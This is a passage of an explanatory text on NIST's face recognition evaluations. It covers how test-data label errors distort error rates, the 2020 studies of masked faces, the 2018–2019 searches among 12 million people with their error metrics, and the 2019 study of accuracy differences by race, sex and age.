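Some tests still have deadlines. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out two phases. NIST sent developers report cards after the first phase, and they had about two months to submit again for the second. This format may be better for a new kind of task, since all developers can fix early mistakes before NIST ranks them. When Biometric Update described NIST's plans, the test of presentation attack detection was on hold because NIST needed more data.

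### Keeping the test useful as algorithms improve

As algorithms get better, mistakes in the test data start to matter more than mistakes by the algorithms. Government files contain errors, and sometimes a clerk has filed photos of two people under one name. The tester treats such a pair as genuine. A good algorithm gives it a low score, correctly, and the tester records a false non-match. If m is the share of "genuine" pairs that really show two people, and nearly all of those score below the threshold, then

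$$\text{measured FNMR} \approx (1-m)\times \text{true FNMR} + m$$

Suppose m is 0.5%. An algorithm with a true FNMR of 2% will have a measured rate of about 2.5%, and the bad labels hardly matter. One with a true FNMR of 0.2% will be measured at about 0.7%, so it is ten times better than the first but looks only about three and a half times better. An algorithm that made no mistakes would still have a measured rate of 0.5%.

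NIST ran into this problem in practice. In July 2019 it introduced a set of mugshots with more reliable identity labels. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that false non-match rates on this set were substantially lower than any in earlier verification reports, so some of what those reports had counted as algorithm error was clerical error. The search test had a similar problem, because some of its images contained tattoos, printed T-shirts or pictures on a wall. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports that correcting for these lowered the miss rates of every algorithm. Nobody had much reason to look for such images when algorithms failed on a tenth of ordinary photos.

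The new mugshots covered 17 years, so NIST could also run a harder test, measuring how accuracy declined as the people in the photos got older. Harder tests like this can still separate good algorithms from very good ones when easier tests no longer do. By August 2026 the leading verification algorithms were getting closer in accuracy on the established tests, and Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, describes competition moving to demographic differences, difficult photos and performance in use. Paravision's figures for its 2025 software also suggest this shift. Compared with its previous version, the company claimed 6.9% fewer errors when verifying photos from border kiosks and 66.6% fewer when searching mugshots with a photo taken in full profile. Paravision chose which figures to highlight, but one would expect profile views to have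 the most room for improvement.

A harder test is of little use if its results can't be compared with earlier ones. The testers in 2000 had no old algorithms to rerun, but NIST now has the entrants' software in its own laboratory. The agreement lets NIST use the software only for the agreed test and to rerun earlier tests if errors turn up. Within those limits, NIST can change the photos and rerun older algorithms on them, so that new results can still be compared with earlier ones.

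Computers are harder to keep constant. NIST closed its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025 to update its computing infrastructure and add new sets of photos, with a reopening date of September 8. Afterward, its iris team noticed that numerical software ran more slowly on identical hardware with a newer operating system. NIST marked the timings of all iris algorithms submitted since September 4, 2025 as provisional while it investigated. Without that warning, a reader comparing an old entry with a new one might have blamed the developer for the slower time. NIST announced another closure of the iris search test for November 2026, with a new limit of two seconds for preparing a template from each image.

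NIST also limits who may enter the search test. A search test compares each photo with a large database, so it uses far more computing than a verification test. Running a weak algorithm can take a lot of machine time and reveal only what a verification test would have shown. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that developers had to demonstrate high accuracy in verification before entering the search test. In October 2026 NIST set a new accuracy threshold for newcomers, according to Singal.

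A capable newcomer can pass the screening quickly. In September 2026, a month before the new threshold, TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer, did well in the search test soon after an impressive first verification result. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, calls it a mystery developer. But the screening means that the published search results come from a selected group, so an agency shouldn't take them as typical of everything on the market.

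### Face masks in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how fast NIST could use this arrangement to answer a new question. In April 2020 US health authorities advised people to wear face coverings in public. Airports and border agencies had cameras that compared travelers with their passport or visa photos, but nobody had reliable figures on how well the software worked when a mask hid the nose and mouth. Travelers could keep their masks on if it worked, but otherwise officers would have to ask each traveler to uncover their face in a crowded hall, or go back to checking documents by hand.

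NIST published its first answer in July 2020, less than four months after that advice. Mei Ngan, Patrick Grother and Kayee Hanaoka, all of NIST, wrote the report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (NIST IR 8311), in collaboration with the Department of Homeland Security. They could work quickly because they already had the algorithms, the photos and the scoring program, and lacked only the masks.

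The team drew the masks digitally. It left the reference photos, which came from applications for immigration benefits, unmasked. The other photos showed travelers entering the United States. Software located the features of each traveler's face and painted a solid mask shape over them. The nine mask variants differed in shape, color and how much of the nose they covered. The team ran 89 algorithms on 6.2 million photos of about a million people. Developers had submitted all the algorithms to NIST before the pandemic, so no developer had prepared for the test.

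At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks. With masks, they failed on about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%. At a gate with 10,000 masked travelers a day, even the best software would have sent about 500 of them to an officer, compared with about 30 without masks.

The details were useful to anyone writing instructions for travelers. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors. Wide masks that reached across the cheeks caused more errors than round ones, and black masks caused more than light blue ones, though the team didn't have time to test color fully. Some algorithms often failed to find a face, and under the usual rule those failures counted as misses. At an unchanged threshold, false matches stayed level or fell slightly, so masks mostly inconvenienced their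 wearers and didn't make it easier to use someone else's passport.

Drawing the masks was fast, and it also let NIST isolate their effect on error. Each masked photo was otherwise identical to an unmasked one, with the same person, camera, light and expression. Photos of people wearing real masks would have differed from unmasked photos in other ways too.

But the drawn masks were flat, uniform and always in place, unlike real ones, which have folds, patterns and logos, and which can slip down or fog glasses. The travelers were also barefaced when they were photographed, so the study couldn't show whether a camera would find and focus on a masked face, or whether a large white patch would make it set the exposure badly. The 5% is best read as an estimate for the matching software alone, and a complete system at an airport could do worse.

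Developers responded within months. The follow-up, *Part 6B* (NIST IR 8331), came out at the end of November 2020 and added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March, for a total of 152. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces as much as tenfold. The best algorithms now missed between 2.4% and 5% of genuine pairs, about the same as the best algorithms on uncovered faces in 2017. The tenfold gains must have come from developers who started far behind, since the leaders were already at 5% and nobody reached 0.5%. NIST hadn't asked developers whether they had redesigned their software for masks, so the timing is the main evidence that they had.

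The follow-up also masked both photos in a pair, and for most algorithms this made false matches 10 to 100 times more common than in the first study. Two strangers in similar masks share a large part of what the camera sees. An office that both enrolled and checked its staff in masks would have had a security problem that the July results did not show, and it would have needed a higher threshold to deal with it.

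Masks then became a regular part of the verification test. Neurotechnology, one of the competing vendors, reports on its page *FRVT 1:1 Verification* that 319 entries had results for masked faces by March 2023.

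## The 2018 test of searches among 12 million people

The mask studies compared one photo with one other. An office that issues driver's licenses has a harder problem, because to catch someone applying for a second license under a new name, it must compare each applicant with everyone who already holds one. That gives its software millions of chances to pick the wrong person. NIST's 2014 search test had covered 1.6 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), published as NIST IR 8238, reported on 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. Most of the photos were mugshots that US law enforcement agencies took between 2002 and 2017. Its successor, IR 8271, followed in September 2019 and brought the total to 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university.

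Academic benchmarks didn't measure what a license office needed to know. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that one popular benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, tested only verification, and at very high false match rates. Another, MegaFace, tested searches, but only for people who were in the database, and its main score was how often the right person ranked first. Most license applicants have no second identity on file, so the office mainly needs to know how often the software raises a false alarm. A developer who knows that the right person is always in the database can also game the test, because the software never has to reject anyone.

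### Two error rates for searches

NIST enrolled N people in a database, with N ranging from 640,000 to 12 million, and ran the same searches each time. It searched for 154,549 people who were in the database, using a newer photo of each, and for 331,254 people who were not. The searches for people who were not enrolled give the false positive identification rate at threshold T:

$$\text{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{searches that return anyone scoring at or above } T}{\text{all searches for people who are not enrolled}}$$

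The searches for enrolled people give the false negative identification rate, or miss rate. It also depends on R, the number of candidates that someone will look at:

$$\text{FNIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{searches where the right person is outside the top } R \text{ or scores below } T}{\text{all searches for people who are enrolled}}$$

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 searches for enrolled people. The right person comes first in 980 of them, between 2nd and 50th in 15, and below 50th in 5. With no threshold, the miss rate is 2% if a reviewer looks only at the first candidate (R = 1) and 0.5% if the reviewer looks at the first 50. Suppose the system's owner then sets a threshold, and 60 of the 980 correct first candidates score below it. The miss rate at R = 1 rises to 8%, although the algorithm ranks people as before.

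Each setting is for a different use. In an investigation, like the police searches described earlier, a person reviews a candidate list of fixed length, so FPIR is always 100% and only the miss rate is useful. In what NIST calls identification, the system returns only candidates who reach the threshold, and most searches for people who aren't enrolled should return nobody. Staff look at a result only when there is an alarm.

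The threshold often depends on how many alarms the staff can handle. Grother and his coauthors give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers to check 10 cases an hour. It might aim for an FPIR of 0.024, which would produce about 240 false alarms a day if nearly all the applicants were honest. That is the most the reviewers could check in 24 hours.

FPIR counts a search once, even if it returns several wrong candidates. NIST therefore also defines selectivity, the average number of wrong candidates per search.

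As in verification, a photo that the software can't process counts as a miss if the person is enrolled and as a correct result if not. If f is the share of photos that fail, and a dagger marks the rates measured on the remaining photos, then

$$\text{FNIR}=f+(1-f)\,\text{FNIR}^{\dagger}\qquad \text{FPIR}=(1-f)\,\text{FPIR}^{\dagger}$$

This treatment suits a door or a boarding gate, where people want the system to recognize them, but it is wrong for catching visa fraud, because an applicant could submit a bad photo on purpose to pass as unknown. Grother and colleagues advise offices that check for visa fraud to investigate a failed photo as if it had raised an alarm.

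### How to read the trade-off curve

NIST plots FPIR on the horizontal axis and FNIR on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. At the right-hand end, the threshold is zero and every search returns someone, as in an investigation. Raising the threshold moves the point left along the curve, making false alarms rarer and misses more common. Lower curves are better, and a flat curve is better than a steep one because the system's owner can cut false alarms without missing many more people.

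Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. On an ordinary axis 10 centimeters long, running from 0 to 100%, every FPIR below 1%, where most automated systems operate, would fall within the first millimeter. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, running from 0.01% to 100%, the values from 0.01% to 1% take up 5 centimeters.

Two algorithms' curves may cross, in which case one is better for investigations and the other for automated alarms. Microsoft and the Chinese developer Yitu are an example. In searches of 12 million people with one photo each, Microsoft's best algorithm from October 2018 failed to put the right person first in 0.52% of searches, and Yitu's in 0.55%. At an FPIR of 0.1%, Microsoft's best missed 15.6% and Yitu's missed 11.1%. Yitu's two figures come from the same version of its software, so the threshold made its misses twenty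 times as common.

An algorithm can produce identical curves for photos from two cameras and still perform differently at a fixed threshold, because that threshold may correspond to a different point on each curve. One camera then produces more false alarms and the other more misses. An owner who never adjusts the threshold will notice this difference, so NIST also draws lines joining the points that share a threshold. It does the same for groups of people.

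The curve's usual name, detection error trade-off (DET), comes from NIST's tests of speaker recognition, in which software decides whether a recorded voice belongs to a particular person. Alvin Martin of NIST and four coauthors proposed the DET curve for those tests in 1997. An older plot, the receiver operating characteristic, showed correct detections against false alarms. The DET curve instead shows missed detections against false alarms, with both axes stretched according to the normal distribution. A system whose scores are normally distributed then produces a straight line, and the curves of good systems no longer crowd into a corner of the plot. NIST's face recognition reports keep the two error axes but mostly use logarithmic scales.

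Reporting errors rather than successes also has a practical advantage, because the consequences of errors grow in proportion to their number. If an access system's hit rate drops from 98.5% to 97%, the number of people stuck at the door doubles, but a reader has to subtract both figures from 100 to see it. Grother and colleagues add that people stop noticing differences between numbers in the high nineties.

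By 2019 ISO/IEC 19795-1 had incorporated some of these metrics, and NIST cites its 2021 edition for both FPIR and FNIR.

### How many errors a tester needs

Even if 331,254 searches produced no false alarms, the rule of three would not support claiming a rate below about one in 110,000. Rates based on only a few errors are also imprecise. If a tester counts 3 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to three times it. George Doddington, one of Martin's coauthors, proposed a rule of 30 for planning tests, under which a tester who counts at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one.

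The lowest miss rate in the 2019 search report was 0.038%, for a Microsoft algorithm that searched 640,000 people and returned up to 50 candidates per search. That rate is based on only 58 misses in 154,549 searches. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.028% to 0.049%, so the third decimal place means little.

The reuse of photos is a much bigger problem in searches than in verification, because the software compares each photo with millions of others. Searching for 331,254 people among 12 million others takes about four trillion comparisons, but more comparisons with the same photo add very little information about other photos. A single blurred photo might resemble thousands of enrolled faces and produce thousands of false matches, all with one cause. The rule of three assumes that comparisons are independent, so applying it to all four trillion would wrongly suggest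 that the test can measure false match rates below one in a trillion.

NIST avoids much of this by counting searches instead of comparisons and never searching for the same person twice. It can then use the ordinary statistics of independent trials. For a measured miss rate of 0.2%, Grother and colleagues calculate that the true rate is no higher than 0.228%, at 99% confidence. For an FPIR of 0.1%, the upper limit is 0.115%. These limits allow for chance in who was searched for, but not in who was enrolled, because every search at a given database size used the same database. The 2002 testers had explored the effect of who was enrolled by forming 12 separate galleries.

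### From one comparison to a whole database

A simple model connects the false match rate in verification with false alarms in a search. If a person isn't enrolled, the chance that one comparison correctly fails to match is 1 − FMR. All N comparisons must fail to match, so if they are independent

$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

With 100,000 people enrolled, FPIR is about 9.5% at an FMR of 0.000001 (one in a million) and about 63% at an FMR of 0.00001. When FPIR is small, it is close to N × FMR, so doubling the database roughly doubles the false alarms. This approximation gives 10% in the first example, which is close enough, but 100% in the second, which is much too high.

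A threshold that is strict for verification can therefore be too loose for a large search. At one false match in a million, a search of 12 million people would return about 12 wrong people on average. Holding FPIR at 0.1% would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate directly would take at least 36 billion independent comparisons.

In this model, the size of the database doesn't affect the score of a genuine comparison, so at a fixed threshold the miss rate stays the same as the database grows. But false alarms increase, and if the owner raises the threshold to limit them, the miss rate rises.

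The model uses the same false match rate for everyone. In practice, some people are more likely to be falsely matched because they have twins, close relatives or very common-looking faces, and rates also differ between demographic groups. In the example with 100,000 people and an average FMR of 0.00001, suppose a tenth of the people searched for produced all the false matches. Their own FMR would be 0.0001, so nearly every search for one of them would raise a false alarm, while searches for everyone else would raise none. The overall FPIR would be about 10%, far below the 63% that the model predicts, although the average number of wrong candidates per search would still be one. Such differences between people may also help explain why the independent-comparison model's predictions for the 2002 searches were so pessimistic.

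Some algorithms depart from the model by design. NIST describes developers who normalize scores, which means the software compares a photo with everyone enrolled and then adjusts each score based on the others. The score for the same two photos may then depend on who else is in the database. Developers can use this to keep FPIR roughly constant as the database grows, so that the owner doesn't have to change the threshold.

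Other algorithms avoid making all N comparisons by arranging the enrolled templates in an index, such as a graph that links similar faces, and following the links toward the closest match. One algorithm from Dermalog, a German company, searched 12 million people in 850 microseconds on a single processor core, less time than any other algorithm needed to search 640,000. But it was much less accurate than a slower Dermalog entry. Building the index takes time, and removing a person from it may not be simple. A tester can't predict such an algorithm's false alarms from its verification results, so NIST runs the searches and counts the false alarms.

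The effect of database size on investigations is much milder. A stranger displaces the right person from first place only by scoring higher, and most genuine scores are well above those of even the closest look-alikes. In the 2019 results, the miss rate with no threshold grew roughly as

$$\text{FNIR}(N,1,0)\approx aN^{b}$$

with a constant a for each algorithm and b around 0.06 for some of the more accurate ones. Doubling the database then raises the miss rate by about 4% of its previous value. NEC's best algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.26% of searches with 640,000 people enrolled and in 0.31% with 12 million. In 2002 each doubling had cost the best system two to three percentage points.

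### What the 2018 algorithms could do

Machine Design's *Facial recognition software improves* reports that search algorithms improved by a factor of 20 since the previous test in 2014, with only 0.2% of searches failing in 2018. At least 30 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from late 2013. Developers told NIST that the gains came from convolutional neural networks, which train on very large sets of photos to learn what features to use.

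Accuracy improved quickly even within the year. In June 2018 NEC's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 3.2% of searches among 12 million people, and by October it failed in 0.31%. Grother and colleagues advised agencies to ask whether their installed software predated these developments. They also suggested that police could revisit unsolved cases, since searches that had returned nothing useful before might now succeed.

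With error rates this low, the testers had to examine individual failures. They looked at 600 searches in which at least one of two leading algorithms had failed to put the right person in the top 50. In about 15% of these, the two photos clearly showed different people, and in about 30%, one photo showed a tattoo of a face. No algorithm could match those pairs correctly, so measured miss rates could not fall below about 0.18%. Clerical errors limit verification results in the same way. After the testers removed the bad images, along with profile views, NEC's miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13% and Microsoft's from 0.52% to 0.37%, so Microsoft's rate went from less than twice NEC's to almost three times NEC's.

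False alarms were harder to clean up. The testers checked the highest-scoring wrong matches from three algorithms, 1,839 pairs in all, for mistakes. They removed only 57, six of which involved T-shirts with pictures of Bob Marley or Che Guevara. For the rest, they judged it very difficult for a human reviewer to tell whether a pair showed twins, unrelated look-alikes, or one person whom a clerk had filed under two names. They estimated that the 12.3 million people included hundreds of thousands of twins.

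At an FPIR of 0.1%, about 331 of the 331,254 searches produce a false alarm, so a few hundred doubtful pairs can largely determine the threshold. The records are therefore partly responsible for the steep rise at the left of the curve. Any large system will have to deal with twins, but recording one person under two identities in the test data makes the algorithm look worse than it is.

The low miss rates also came from good photos, taken with an attendant present. The 2019 search report compares mugshots with pictures from cheap webcams and with "wild" photos by press and amateur photographers. At an FPIR of 1%, four of the algorithms had these miss rates:

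| Algorithm | Mugshots | Webcam photos | Wild photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-3 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Yitu-4 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| Microsoft-5 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| Idemia-5 | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.0% |

Of the four algorithms, NEC's was the best on mugshots and the worst on wild photos. A buyer who used the mugshot ranking to choose an algorithm for a press archive would have picked the worst of the four for that job.

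Old photos caused more misses than large databases did. NIST enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with photos taken up to 18 years later. At an FPIR of 0.1%, NEC-2 missed 0.7% of people when the search photo was taken within two years and 2.7% when it was taken 14 to 18 years later. Microsoft-4's miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9%. With no threshold, its miss rate after the longest gap was 1.6%. It still ranked the right person first in nearly every search, but for many people the score had dropped too low to distinguish them from strangers.

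### The leaders since 2018

NIST soon added harder photos. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) includes photos from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travelers, which resemble cash machines. Nobody had originally intended the kiosk photos for automated recognition. Faces in them were often cut off at the edge or tilted sharply downward, and even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20% of people. On mugshots of 12 million people, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% at an FPIR of 0.1%, and the others in the comparison missed more than 8%.

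By February 2023, different developers led on different kinds of photos. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia matched 99.88% of mugshot searches among 12 million people, a miss rate of 0.12%. SenseTime led on mugshots at another database size and on webcam photos. CloudWalk led on profile views and on photos from immigration lanes and kiosks, and NEC led on mugshots more than 12 years old.

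In August 2026 the leading algorithms were closer in accuracy. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes vendors competing on large databases, profile views and performance in real use as the gaps narrowed. That month the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's search scenarios, including every type of mugshot search. Vendors naturally advertise their best categories, and IDEMIA trailed a competitor in the other scenarios.

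Small differences between the most accurate algorithms may not matter in practice. In a test with 154,549 searches for enrolled people, an algorithm with a miss rate of 0.12% misses about 185, and one with a rate of 0.13% misses about 200. If NIST repeated the test with different people, chance alone could change either total by about 27. NIST can compare the algorithms more precisely than these margins suggest because they all run the same searches, but a difference of 15 misses would still be a weak reason to choose a supplier.

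As of December 2025, NIST's results page listed accuracy with no threshold and accuracy at a high threshold in separate tables, with further tables for speed and for differences between groups. It had no overall ranking. A police force looking for leads and an airline boarding passengers by face should start from different tables, and may reasonably buy different algorithms.

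## The 2019 study of differences by race, sex and age

In December 2019 NIST published NIST IR 8280, its largest study of how face recognition errors differ between groups of people. NIST had already compared men with women and young people with old in its 2002 test, and its verification reports had included figures by sex, age and race since 2017. Those figures were mostly for engineers, but by 2019 campaigners, journalists and policymakers were arguing about whether face recognition was biased.

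### The dispute that prompted the study

Grother and colleagues trace the argument to work at two universities. A report from Georgetown University drew on earlier studies of group differences. It described how bias could arise in face recognition and how it could affect policing, and it discussed regulation.

The other work was MIT's research on sex classifiers, which many people cited against face recognition although it had not tested recognition. Joy Buolamwini's *Gender Shades* (2017), the best-known example, found that two commercial products misclassified the sex of almost 35% of black women. IBM, whose classifier had done badly, produced a better one and reported that skin type by itself had little effect on the classifier's decisions. Others suspected that some photos of dark-skinned people in the MIT dataset were underexposed.

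There was much less evidence about recognition. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had run four verification algorithms on mugshots of about 10,000 African Americans and 2,800 white people. They found roughly ten times as many false matches among the African Americans, but fewer false non-matches. A study of 389 university volunteers found about ten times as many false matches among Asian people as among white people. Both studies included algorithms that Grother and colleagues considered too inaccurate to represent commercial products. No one had published a comparison of how search algorithms performed on different groups.

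### The photos and the labels

NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The developers, mostly companies, had already submitted the algorithms to NIST's regular tests. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the photos, which came from four kinds of government file:

| Photos | Label for race or origin | Quality | Main use in the study |
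|---|---|---|---|
| US mugshots | Race | High | Differences by race, and all searches |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Country of birth | High | False matches by country, sex and age |
| Visa applications | Country of birth | High | False matches by age, including children |
| Travelers entering the US | Country of birth | Lower | False non-matches, compared with application photos |

Only the mugshots had a label for race, so for the other photos NIST used country of birth as a stand-in. It limited this analysis to 24 countries that have had relatively little long-distance immigration, and grouped them into seven regions: Eastern Europe, Central America, West Africa, the Caribbean, East Africa, South Asia and East Asia. The stand-in is imperfect, since someone of Indian descent born in Nairobi counts as East African. But a border agency knows where its travelers were born and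 usually doesn't know their race, so country of birth may be the more useful label there.

### One threshold for everyone

As in the 2002 test, NIST set one threshold per algorithm in each experiment and measured both error rates for each group at that threshold. Many academic studies instead adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared the false non-match rates. This adjustment removes the differences in false match rates, which the study should also measure.

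Suppose an algorithm has these error rates for two groups:

| Threshold | Group A: FMR | Group A: FNMR | Group B: FMR | Group B: FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.000005 | 0.9% | 0.0001 | 0.9% |

To get a false match rate (FMR) of 0.0001 in both groups, a researcher uses a threshold of 0.60 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The researcher then reports that the algorithm fails to match 0.5% of genuine pairs in group A and 0.9% in group B. A reader would conclude that members of group B will have more trouble getting through the door.

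The door, however, uses one threshold for everyone. If it is 0.60, the system turns away legitimate users from both groups equally often, but out of 100,000 impostor attempts within each group, it accepts 10 in group A and 200 in group B. The paper missed this twentyfold difference in security, and users will never experience the difference it did report.

Grother and colleagues discounted one earlier study partly for this reason. The study found better verification for men, older people and white people, but it compared FNMR at equal FMR and didn't explain how it had paired the impostors.

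NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the main study, plots a separate error trade-off curve for each combination of race and sex, and marks the points that share a threshold. A vertical gap between two groups' marks shows a difference in false non-matches, and a horizontal gap shows a difference in false matches.

The curves were based on about 3 million impostor comparisons for each combination of race and sex, enough to produce about 300 false matches at an FMR of 0.0001. The number of genuine comparisons ranged from about 11,000 for Asian women to nearly 2 million for black men. An FNMR of 0.5% for Asian women would mean only about 55 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be a quarter higher or lower.

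This approach predated NIST's study. The Florida researchers had already pointed out that trade-off curves alone are inadequate for comparing groups. The term "demographic differential" came from an international technical report that was still in draft. A paper from the Department of Homeland Security had already distinguished between a difference in scores and a difference in outcomes, which arises only when someone compares the scores with a threshold. NIST's contribution was to apply the method to nearly the whole industry at once.

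### Pairing impostors who resemble each other

Testers traditionally formed impostor pairs at random or compared everyone with everyone else. Grother and colleagues think this practice came from fingerprint testing, where it does little harm. Genes seem to have little influence on the details of a fingerprint, so a stranger of the same sex and ethnicity is no more likely than any other stranger to have a similar one. But relatives and people with shared ancestry often have similar faces.

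To measure how much the pairing matters, NIST compared each of 442,019 application photos with 441,517 photos of other people, which produced about 195 billion impostor scores. It did this with each of 126 verification algorithms, making about 25 trillion comparisons in total. It set each algorithm's threshold at the score that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 for random pairs from a separate collection of mugshots.

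The team then sorted the pairs by the country, sex and age group of both people. With 24 countries, two sexes and five age groups, there are

$$24^2 \times 2^2 \times 5^2 = 57{,}600$$

combinations. In only 240 of them do the two people share all three characteristics. Pairs that hardly any algorithm would confuse therefore dominate an average over all the combinations. Suppose the FMR is 0.001 for fully matched pairs and zero for all others. The average over all combinations is then 0.001/240, or about 0.000004, and the tester would report a rate 240 times too low for the pairs that matter.

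Pairs of people matched by country, sex and age matter because real impostors choose whom to impersonate. A man who wants to cross a border on a stolen passport will look for one belonging to a man of about his own age and ethnicity. For the Imperial College London algorithm that Grother and colleagues used as their main example, matching pairs in this way raised the false match rate more than tenfold within every country, compared with random pairing.

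Matched impostors score higher, so a tester who wants a particular false match rate must raise the threshold, which raises the false non-match rate. NIST had already adopted matched pairs in its regular verification reports, and Australia's foreign ministry, which sponsors its own tests, used only pairs of the same sex.

### False matches often differed by a factor of 10 to 100

The largest differences were in false matches. With the high-quality application photos, most algorithms had an FMR close to the target for pairs of Eastern Europeans. Rates were highest for pairs of people from East Africa, West Africa or East Asia, and elevated but somewhat lower for South Asians and Central Americans. For East Africans, the rate was often about 100 times the target. Grother and colleagues compare this with replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

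Their charts include detailed results for men aged 36 to 50, paired with other men of the same age group and country. These are the rates for the Imperial College algorithm and for one from the Chinese developer Yitu, with the threshold for each set at a nominal rate of 1 in 33,000:

| Both men born in | Imperial College | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,400 |
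| China | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 700 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

Both algorithms were among the more accurate in the study, so an agency could not avoid these differences just by choosing an algorithm with a low overall error rate.

Almost every algorithm had its highest rate for Somali faces. The team first suspected mistakes in the data, such as photos of one person under two names. But the rate was also high when a man born in Somalia was compared with one born in Ethiopia, and it is unlikely that the records so often gave one person two countries of birth. The sample of Somali men was small by the study's standards, with 2,632 photos of 1,974 men, but it gave more than 1.7 million comparisons. Most of the Somali women wore head coverings that left only the face visible, which might have made them look more alike to the software, but this can't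 explain the results for men, who almost never wore anything on their heads.

False matches were typically two to five times as common among women as among men. The effects of sex and origin compound. For one cluster of algorithms, the false match rate for pairs of West African women was about 0.003, 100 times the target of 0.00003 that NIST had set using white men.

False match rates also varied with age, and were lowest for middle-aged adults and highest for the very old and the very young. At a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 overall, the Imperial College algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 100 pairs of children aged four or under. Young children were hard to tell apart even when they were of different sexes, which was rarely true of adults.

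The mugshots gave the clearest results about race within the United States. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 10,000 pairs of different white men falsely matched, then applied the same threshold to the other groups. For the Imperial College algorithm, the false match rate was about 2.5 times as high for black men, 10 times as high for black women, 47 times as high for American Indian men and 68 times as high for American Indian women. The team did not know why the rates for American Indians were so high. Fingerprints had confirmed the identities in the mugshot files, so labeling errors were an unlikely cause.

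In its press release, NIST reported more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. That range is right for the study as a whole, but the factor of 100 came largely from comparisons between countries. For African American men, the difference was much smaller, at least with the algorithm that NIST chose as its example. NIST also defined a differential in the press release as a difference in how well an algorithm matches two photos of the same person. That definition describes false non-matches, but the study's main finding was about false matches.

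### Some Chinese algorithms reversed the pattern

Yitu's algorithm had about the same false match rate for Chinese men as for Polish men. Several other algorithms developed in China, including those from Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, also had much lower false match rates for East Asian faces than most algorithms did. These results show that high false match rates for East Asians are not inevitable.

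The obvious explanation is that a developer in China probably has many more photos of Chinese people to train on, so its network can learn the features that distinguish them. Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photos of Chinese nationals. NIST quotes Grother as calling the results "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

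But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Other accurate Chinese algorithms, from SenseTime, Deepglint and Alphaface, had the usual high rates for East Asians. Algorithms from two developers in South Asia did no better than others on South Asian faces. Yitu's algorithm also had lower rates than most for West Africans, and a large collection of Chinese photos doesn't obviously explain that. Developers didn't have to disclose their training data, so NIST used the company's location as a rough guide to it. A controlled experiment would train the same network on different mixtures of photos, but NIST could not do this because it tested finished algorithms as black boxes.

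### False non-matches depended on the photos

Differences between groups in false non-match rates were usually smaller than a factor of three, and they varied more from one algorithm to another. Which group had the higher rate also depended on the photos used.

In the mugshots, black people had the lowest false non-match rates, and Asian people and American Indians had the highest. At one threshold, the Imperial College algorithm failed to match 0.2% of genuine pairs of black men, 0.6% of white men, 0.4% of black women, 0.8% of white women and 1.7% of American Indian women. The highest rate is about eight times the lowest, so differences can exceed a factor of three. Grother and colleagues warn that race may not be the cause. If more time had passed between the two photos for some groups than for others, aging could have produced the same pattern.

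When NIST compared application photos with pictures taken at the border, the results for black people were very different. People born in Africa and the Caribbean now had the highest false non-match rates. The team found that dark-skinned travelers were often underexposed in the border photos because there was bright light behind them. The police had taken the mugshots under much better conditions. In the late 1990s the FBI had asked NIST to develop guidelines for mugshot photography, and the people who wrote them had considered how to light both dark and light skin.

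This suggests that an agency can reduce these differences with better lighting and cameras that adjust the exposure for the face. The team had not measured brightness or contrast, though, and the differences could have had other causes. For example, the border cameras were mounted at a fixed height, so tall travelers might have had more of the bright ceiling lights behind them.

A better algorithm also reduces false non-matches. On the border photos, the algorithms' false non-match rates ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10%. VisionLabs' algorithm kept its rate below 1% for every group except Liberian and Somali women aged 45 or under, for whom it was below 1.4%. A traveler who fails to match can usually try again.

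Better photography would do much less to reduce false matches, in which the software identifies two different people as the same person. The largest differences between groups in false matches appeared in photos that were already well lit and properly posed.

### Searches and the algorithms without a detectable difference

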